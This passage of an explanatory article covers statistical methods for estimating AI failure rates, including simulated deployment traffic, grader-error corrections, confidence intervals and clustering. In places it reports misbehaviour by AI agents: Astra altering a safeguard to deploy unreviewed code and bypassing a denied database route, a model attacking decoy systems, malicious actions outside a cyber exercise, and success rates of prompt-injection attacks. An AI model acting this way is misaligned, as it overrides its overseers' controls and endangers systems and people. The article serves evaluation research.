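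The simulation did better than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. In nine categories the rate had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, so the old rate was already a good guess, and the simulation was closer in only three of them. Developers mostly need forecasts for larger changes, and in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

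The team also compared the simulation with difficult prompts. Across all three releases, 13 rates for disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts for 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had passed all the prompts, so the results could not show a change.

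Difficult prompts gave more accurate estimates when Williams and colleagues used past releases to convert the prompts' scores into estimated rates. The simulation was closer to the measured rate in 6 of 9 categories, but the difficult prompts were closer for harassment, with an estimate of 47.6 against a measured 63.4. The simulation had originally been closer in 8 of the 9, but after seeing the outcomes the team found and fixed a mistake that had made the difficult-prompt estimates less accurate. They say the final comparison shouldn't count as confirmatory.

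To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. Because neither the model nor the conversations changed, any systematic difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation turned out to cause most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask next month.

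By July 2026 OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably. The GPT-5.6 card reports a median error of 1.2-fold when the company replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. That figure measures only how well the simulation reproduces a known deployment, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.5-fold error of the earlier forecasts.

The same card forecasts 8.6 harassment failures per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% fewer than the 56 per 100,000 (0.056%) in the GPT-5.5 card. Most of that drop probably comes from the change in method, because when OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation, it found significant changes only in sexual content and mental health. OpenAI also says that it can't fairly check the GPT-5.5 card's forecasts against real traffic because the measurements are no longer comparable, so the 0.056% remains an unverified estimate.

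Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT models. For the three GPT-5 releases, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. The errors with WildChat were largest for failures that involve tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had one or two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

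### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because the agent runs commands, edits files and contacts other systems. The files may have changed since the original session, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. For GPT-5.5, this simulator had access to the original session and the exact state of the code at the time.

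OpenAI checks the simulator by showing a judge model the real session and the replayed one and asking which is real. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the replay half the time. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the judge picked the replay 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% once the simulator had the original session, the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. For Astra the figure was 42.6%, so the judge still identified the real session somewhat more often than chance.

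For the Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the final turn of each. Its monitor flagged Astra at severity level 3 or above in 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol in 73 (0.135%), a reduction of 53%. Because both models were given the same tasks, a difference in workload can't explain the result, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the counts are so small. Astra showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more often than Sol did. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, the reduction was 57%.

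The two percentages cover only tasks that used at least one tool and whose files OpenAI could reconstruct. OpenAI's engineers may also give agents more access than most customers do. The company treats the result as evidence about risk inside OpenAI rather than a direct measure of safety for customers.

These ordinary tasks also produced failures that had not appeared in harder tests. In the replayed office work, Astra altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code, and in another task it wrote directly to a database after being denied access through the normal route. Astra never tried to get around a block in the Auto-review test. It also never attacked the decoy systems that OpenAI had planted in a set of very difficult hacking problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs.

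### Rare failures and new uses

In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July card, the blogger thezvi welcomed OpenAI's move towards estimates from real traffic, arguing that it matters little if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, so long as hateful output is rare in practice. This argument is reasonable for failures that do limited harm each time, but much weaker for a failure that could kill someone. OpenAI itself recommends targeted tests for severe but uncommon risks.

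A sample of ordinary traffic contains too few rare failures to measure how often they occur. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million would still happen about 100 times daily.

Researchers have tried to estimate such rates without millions of tests. One approach, importance sampling, draws outputs from a source that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a less safe version of a model is 1,000 times as likely to produce each harmful output. If it produces 10 of them in 10,000 attempts, each counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimate for the real model is one in a million. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blended a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less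 safe variant and needed about a thirtieth as many samples as plain testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular question. To turn that into a prevalence, a developer would also need to know how often people ask the question.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small test sets to predict failures at the scale of a full release, and finds that the predictions can depend on which test set the researchers start with.

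None of these methods helps much with uses that don't exist yet. Past conversations contain no requests for a tool that the developer launches next month, and prompts built from old failures have the same limitation. Testers have to imagine the new situation and build it. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for Astra by simulating hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacks on simulated open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

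## Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Most published failure rates are based on counts of outputs that a grader marked as failures, and the grader is usually another AI model. Models can grade far more outputs than people can, but they miss some failures and flag some acceptable outputs. When failures are rare, the mistaken flags can outnumber the real failures.

Like a filter, a grader has a sensitivity (the share of real failures that it flags) and a specificity (the share of acceptable outputs that it passes). A grader's mistakes change the error rate that the developer publishes, not what users see.

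### From the observed rate to the true rate

The observed rate is the share of outputs that the grader flags. It includes the real failures that the grader catches and the acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a chatbot fails in 0.1% of its answers, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 99,900 acceptable answers, or about 500. The observed rate is therefore about 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate.

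The same grader understates the rate when failures are common:

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.54% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% |
| 2% | 2.29% |
| 10% | 9.45% |
| 20% | 18.4% |

The grader's misses and mistaken flags cancel out when the true rate is about 4.8%. Far below that, the observed rate barely changes when the true rate falls. Halving the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would lower the observed rate by only about 8%.

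To recover the true rate, first collect the terms that contain it:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Then subtract the last term from both sides and divide:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.1%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags acceptable outputs as often as failures. When it is 0, no correction is possible, because the observed rate would be the same whatever the true rate was.

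### When the grader's error rates are themselves estimates

The correction needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and developers have to estimate both by comparing the grader's labels with people's. Suppose pharmacists identify 400 acceptable answers and the grader flags two of them. The estimated specificity is 99.5%, which gives the right result in the example, but another 400 answers could easily have produced a different count:

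| Mistaken flags in 400 | Estimated specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.66% |
| 1 | 99.75% | 0.38% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 99.25% | −0.18% |

One more mistaken flag makes the corrected rate negative, which a true rate cannot be. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that this happens when no true rate could have produced the observed rate with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

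The grader mistakenly flagged two of 400 acceptable answers, so the 95% interval for the share it flags by mistake runs from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The observed 0.59% could therefore consist entirely of mistaken flags or almost entirely of real failures. Even if the developer knew the grader's sensitivity exactly, people would have to check about 95,000 acceptable answers to estimate the corrected rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

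A well-known study of coronavirus antibodies had this problem, with almost the same numbers. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, and 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, they reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which implied 50 to 85 times the official count. But they estimated the test's specificity from 401 samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) allowed for the uncertainty in the test's error rates and found a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the share infected, so the data were compatible with almost no infections.

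Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. It lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which another study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

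### Three methods for model graders

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI graders. It adds a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the large set that the grader labels and the smaller calibration set that people also label. The method treats the human labels as the truth and assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. The share of failures can differ between the sets, so a developer can add many known failures to the calibration set that would take months to find in ordinary traffic.

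In the main simulation, the grader accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. It labelled 1,000 answers, and the calibration set had 200 answers. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 levels of accuracy, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals built around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few levels where the two kinds of mistake roughly cancelled out.

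The team also used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Correcting with a small calibration set can also make the ranking of models less accurate. With 10% of the data used for calibration, GPT-4.1's raw labels put the six models in the right order in 86 of 100 random splits of the data, but the corrected rates did so in only 46. With 40% used for calibration, the corrected rates gave the right order in 75 splits, compared with 61 for the raw labels.

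For the chatbot with a 0.1% failure rate, suppose the calibration set contains the 400 acceptable answers and 100 known failures, of which the grader flags 90. The formula from Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.76%. This interval accurately reflects what the developer knows, but it is too wide for a buyer to tell whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.5%.

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, design a test for that question. It works like this:

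1. People label a small set of outputs, and the developer uses it to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.
2. The developer works out what share of outputs the grader would flag if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
3. The developer subtracts a margin from that share to allow for chance in both sets of labels.
4. The model passes if the grader flags a smaller share of the large set than the resulting threshold.

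The method assumes that both sets are random samples of the same outputs. It keeps the chance of passing a model whose true failure rate is over the limit close to a chosen level, such as 5%. This guarantee is approximate. It becomes more accurate as the sets grow, but Feng and colleagues warn that it may be less precise when failures are rare. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, when the grader was accurate, the method passed more of the models that were under the limit than human labels alone did.

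A limit of 25% is far above the rates developers usually publish. If the limit were 0.2% and the developer had the same 500 calibration answers, the margin would be so large that the chatbot would pass only if the grader flagged fewer than about 0.1% of its answers. But this grader flags about 0.5% of the answers from a chatbot that never fails, so even that chatbot would fail the test.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of a small number of human labels. They estimate the failure rate, the sensitivity and the specificity together, choosing the values that make all the observed labels most likely. They also restrict the grader's error rates to a plausible range, normally a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This stops the estimates from drifting to implausible values, but biases them if the true error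 rates lie outside the range.

The method reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that estimates the grader's error rates separately for outputs where the grader is more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. Because these figures are for squared error, the typical error fell by less, at most about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

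Shen and colleagues prove their results only for a simplified version in which the developer fixes the grader's error rates at single values. In that version, when the true failure rate is 0.1%, an error in the assumed specificity biases the estimate about 1,000 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. A developer with rare failures should therefore devote most of its calibration effort to acceptable outputs.

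### Where to spend human labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects the observed rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of outputs, the grader labels the same sample, and the developer subtracts the difference from the grader's overall rate:

estimated rate = grader's rate on the large set − (grader's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Suppose the grader flags 0.59% of the 100,000 answers. In a sample of 5,000 other answers, it flags 29 and people find five failures. The grader therefore overcounts by 24 in 5,000, or 0.48%. Subtracting this from 0.59% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.11%.

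Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size and that, in large samples, it varies less by chance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, the human-labelled sample must resemble the large set. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the sample contains a different share of failures, so a developer can't simply add known failures to it. Feng and colleagues found that tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than their own, but they prefer to estimate the grader's error rates because those help developers choose a grader.

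A more direct approach is to have people recheck every answer that the grader flagged, along with a random sample of the rest. The formulas in these papers, along with standard sampling theory, make it possible to compare the methods in the 0.1% example. In each case, people label 5,000 answers:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.12 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic version | 0.10 |
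| Human labels alone | 0.045 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | 0.042 |
| Rechecking all 590 flagged answers and 4,410 others | 0.018 |

In this example, both the Rogan–Gladen correction and the basic version of prediction-powered inference are less precise than ignoring the grader and counting the failures that people find, because the grader's mistaken flags add more noise than its correct flags remove. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a grader with 90% sensitivity would improve on human labels alone only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.07% of acceptable answers. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena met the equivalent standard there, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference, PPI++, gives the grader's labels less weight when they are noisy. Here the weight falls to about 0.15, so the result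 is only slightly better than human labels alone.

Rechecking works better here because the grader finds likely failures and people make the final decision on each one. They would confirm 90 of the 590 flagged answers as failures and reject the rest. The grader also missed ten failures among the 99,410 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 4,410 of these would contain none of the ten about 64% of the time. The estimate would then be 0.09%, slightly too low, and the developer should report that the true rate could be as high as about 0.16%.

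Without the sample of unflagged answers, the developer could not estimate how many failures the grader missed. This gap is common in medicine, where, according to Walter in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, usually only people with at least one positive result get the confirming procedure. Rechecking only the flagged answers gives an AI developer a minimum failure rate, which is still useful if the developer describes it as a minimum.

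### When the mistakes depend on the model

All these methods can go wrong if a developer measures a grader's error rates on one model's outputs and applies them to another's. OpenAI's hate test, in which permitted translations lowered GPT-5.5's score to 0.868, may be an example. The system card doesn't report how many translations the grader marked as violations. If GPT-5.5's true failure rate was 5.7%, the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking's, more than half of the outputs the grader flagged were acceptable, and the grader's specificity was only about 92%.

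Suppose GPT-5.4 had refused more of the translation requests. The grader would have made fewer mistakes on its outputs, so the specificity measured on them would have been too high for GPT-5.5, and the correction would have left most of the apparent decline in place. Reading the flagged outputs works better for this kind of error, because one misapplied rule explains many of the flags and the developer can rewrite the grader's instructions. But a developer may be less likely to look for such an error when it makes a new model seem better.

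In a second possible example from the same card, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in replayed conversations. OpenAI believes its software for removing identifying details may cause false positives in this category, and that these may affect the two models differently. For instance, if the software deleted a name from the user's message, the name could look invented when the model used it in its reply.

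Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but in the raw labels from two AI graders it appeared to be 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. When Fiedler applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates for both models, the estimates got worse, and Gemma appeared to be 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

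The graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Youden's J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so when J is low, a small mismatch in the error rates becomes a large error in the result. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model before trusting any correction, and making a weaker claim when J is low.

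### When people disagree

The methods so far treat human labels as the truth, but people also make mistakes and disagree. Suppose two pharmacists independently check 1,000 answers:

| | Second pharmacist: wrong | Second pharmacist: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: wrong | 5 | 5 |
| First pharmacist: acceptable | 5 | 985 |

The two pharmacists agree on 99% of the answers, but they would agree on about 98% by chance because each marks only 1% as wrong. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement. The failure rate is 0.5% if both pharmacists must mark an answer as wrong, 1% if the developer relies on either one alone, and 1.5% if a mark from either is enough. A published failure rate therefore needs to come with the rule for settling disagreements.

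Human mistakes also distort the grader's measured error rates. Suppose reviewers find all 100 real failures in the 100,000 answers but also mark 0.2% of the acceptable answers as failures by mistake. Of the roughly 300 answers marked as failures, about 200 are then acceptable. The grader flags 90 of the real failures and perhaps one of the others, so its sensitivity appears to be about 30% instead of 90%. Having a second person review every answer that the first marked as a failure would remove many of these mistakes and take only about 300 extra checks.

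For some categories, more checking won't produce agreement. Two careful people can disagree about whether a joke is harassment because they hold different standards. Lee and colleagues suggest that in such cases the quantity to estimate may be the spread of human judgements. Feng and colleagues suggest treating the true label as something that nobody observes directly. A simpler option is to publish two rates, one under a strict reading and one under a lenient reading.

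### Shared blind spots

A grader may also miss a failure for the same reason the model produced it. If both learned a wrong dose from the same web pages, the model will give that dose and the grader will pass it. Suppose two chatbots each fail in 2% of answers, and the second is from the same family as the grader. The grader has 99.5% specificity and catches 90% of the first chatbot's failures but only 60% of the second's. The observed failure rates would be 2.29% and 1.69%, so the second chatbot's rate would look about a quarter lower.

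Developers often use their own models as graders. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to monitor GPT-5.5's reasoning in one set of tests. But belonging to the same family as the model being graded doesn't always explain a grader's weaknesses. Of Fiedler's two graders, Mistral Large was even worse at judging Gemma 3's biology answers than Gemma 4 31B, the only one related to Gemma 3. A grader's labels therefore still need to be checked against people's, even when the grader comes from another company.

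Graders can also miss kinds of failure that their instructions don't describe. To test this, OpenAI removed the description of each known type of misbehaviour in turn from its monitor's instructions, then ran the monitor on examples of that type. Of the cases that the full monitor had put at severity level 3, the reduced versions rated 95% at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. For a new kind of misbehaviour, a published level 3 rate could therefore be less than half the true rate.

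*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* raises the possibility that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. Human labels would reveal failures that the grader missed only if people checked outputs it had passed and could recognise the failures themselves. A pharmacist with a reference book can recognise a wrong dose, but a reviewer looking for a subtle flaw in a long piece of code may need to run it or write new tests. A reviewer who only reads the code quickly could miss the same flaw as the grader.

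## Uncertainty when failures are few or none are seen

Even with a perfect grader, chance affects any rate measured on a small sample. Anthropic measured its filter's 17% miss rate, about nine misses, on just 52 real dangerous actions, because such cases arise only when an agent attempts something dangerous. If the filter's true miss rate is 17%, one set of 52 actions might contain six misses and another twelve.

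### Intervals for a small count

The usual textbook interval starts from the standard error. With p for the observed rate and n for the number of cases:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For nine misses in 52, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 7.0% to 27.6%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. When failures are rare, the curve fits poorly because a count can't fall below zero. One failure in 100 cases gives an interval from about −1% to 3%. No failures gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to fail.

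The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from the true rate being considered. With z = 1.96, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve. For nine misses, its lower end is the true rate at which nine or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely, updates that assumption with the test results, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution.

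The last column of the table gives the share of intervals that would contain the true rate if a system failed in 1% of cases and many developers each tested 100 cases:

| Method | 9 misses in 52 | 0 misses in 52 | Intervals containing a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 7.0% to 27.6% | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 9.4% to 29.7% | 0% to 6.9% | 92% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 8.2% to 30.3% | 0% to 6.8% | 98% |
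| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 9.4% to 29.8% | 0.05% to 6.7% | 92% |

With nine misses, the choice of method makes little difference, and Anthropic's filter probably misses between about 9% and 30% of dangerous actions. The choice matters much more when failures are rarer. If the true rate were 1%, 37% of the developers would see no failures in their 100 cases, and the normal approximation would give each of them an interval of zero width.

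Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 questions. The 95% normal intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller sets. The simulation drew true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so few were close to zero, where the normal approximation is worst. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, also did badly, partly because resampling a set with no failures never produces one.

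Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than necessary. For a safety claim, the exact interval may still be the better choice because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, as long as the cases are independent.

### When no failures are seen

If a system fails at rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

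(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. The rule gives a one-sided 95% bound, so software that returns a two-sided exact 95% interval will give an upper limit of about 3.7/n instead.

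*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to public sets of harmful requests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses them all could still fail on up to 0.57% of such prompts. Refusing all 520 also does little to distinguish between two low failure rates, since that result is only about 1.3 times as likely at a true rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the filter on. If all 720 attempts are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% (3/720) on the attack success rate. If the ten runs of a scenario always end the same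 way, there are effectively only 72 results, and the bound is about 4% (3/72).

Which bound applies depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. The 0.4% bound holds for the average success rate across these 72 scenarios, provided the attempts were separate runs. But a customer will face other attacks, and the bound for scenarios that merely resemble the 72 could be as high as 4%.

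The zero is also weak evidence of how much the filter contributed. Without the filter or other added safeguards, the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, which matches two successes in 2,160 runs if three models had 720 runs each. If the filter made no difference and the runs were independent, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes fell in the unfiltered half of the test.

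### Clustering and effective sample size

Results that share a scenario, template or source document tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call this clustering, and they measure it with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if sharing a source makes no difference and 1 if every case from the same source gives the same result. With m cases per source:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

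The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give about the same precision. For the 72 scenarios with ten runs each:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.1% |

Kaur notes that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent cases gives only an approximate bound. A model that describes the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial, is better when the exact bound matters.

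When failures are rare and come from a few weak scenarios, ρ is roughly the failure rate within those scenarios. In Anthropic's earlier computer-use tests of Opus 5, all the successful attacks came from one of 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded, so ρ was about 0.07. With 200 attempts per scenario, even a ρ this low gives a design effect of about 15, so the 2,800 attempts gave only about as much information as 190 independent ones.

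ρ can't be estimated from a test without failures, because the results don't vary, so the estimate has to come from other results. In the Trajectory Labs test, 42 of 720 attack attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in its own reviewed mode. Those successes could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. Knowing the number of scenarios would help show how strongly such attacks cluster, although Claude's weak points may be different.

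Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well earlier results predict the effect of drawing problems from few sources. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many versions with different details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed about as wide as before, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

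The estimated ρ was 0.74, which gives a design effect of about 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates provided about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu widened the intervals using a ρ estimated from separate questions, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the clustered sets. Intervals corrected using only the test's own ten templates contained it 85% of the time. On a set of programming tasks, where ρ was only about 0.04, results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one.

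AI evaluators have been advised to account for clustering since at least 2024, when Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended standard errors that allow for questions sharing a passage of text. Anthropic found that, on popular tests, these can be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found this year that typical evaluations still report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

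Miller's correction doesn't help when no failures are seen, because its standard error is then also zero. In simulations of small, clustered datasets, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

NIST proposes using generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes results for 22 language models on three tests. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies. Their repeated answers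 to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but the questions in that task varied more in difficulty. Asking each question ten times would therefore add less information on the table task than on the fallacy task, and a developer with a fixed budget would do better to write more table questions.

Trials also have to be counted in the same unit as failures. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact interval for prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't work out the rate per response. Similarly, an expert who tries 100 attacks in a row, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100.

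### How many cases a claim needs

The rule of three can also be used to estimate how many cases a developer must test to support a claimed failure rate. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs 299,572 independent cases without a failure. A claim such as Pieces Technologies' "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% would require this much evidence. The number of cases grows about tenfold for each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate, from 299 for 1 in 100 to about 3 million for 1 in a million.

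A few failures don't rule out the claim, but they make it more expensive:

| Failures seen | Cases needed to claim a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 1,696,000 |

These figures assume that the developer fixed the number of cases in advance. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 cases and, if exactly one fails, extends the test to 474,000 hoping for no more failures. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of passing at one stage or the other is about 7.6% instead of 5%. Further extensions increase this chance.

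A system also has to be much better than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the claimed limit, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 300,000 cases without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in a million, the chance is about 74%.

Clustering multiplies all these numbers by the design effect. If the test uses ten wordings of each question and ρ is 0.1, the 300,000 cases become about 570,000.

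Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. A developer can rule out a 1% failure rate with 299 prompts if none of them produces a failure. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A test with AdvBench would detect that fall about 23% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts, and a test with it would detect the fall 59% of the time.

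### Failures too rare to observe

Nobody can test a billion requests before every release, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from a small test. A model's replies vary from run to run, so a query that has so far led only to safe replies can still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The method works like this:

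1. The developer draws a sample of queries, such as 1,000, from the kind the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, the developer estimates the elicitation probability p, either by running the query many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful sentence.
3. The developer converts each p into a score, −log(−log p).
4. The developer takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line between each score and the logarithm of its rarity (1 in 1,000 for the highest, 1 in 500 for the next, and so on).
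5. The developer extends the line to the number of queries expected after release and converts the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the highest values approach a Gumbel distribution, in which this relationship is a line.

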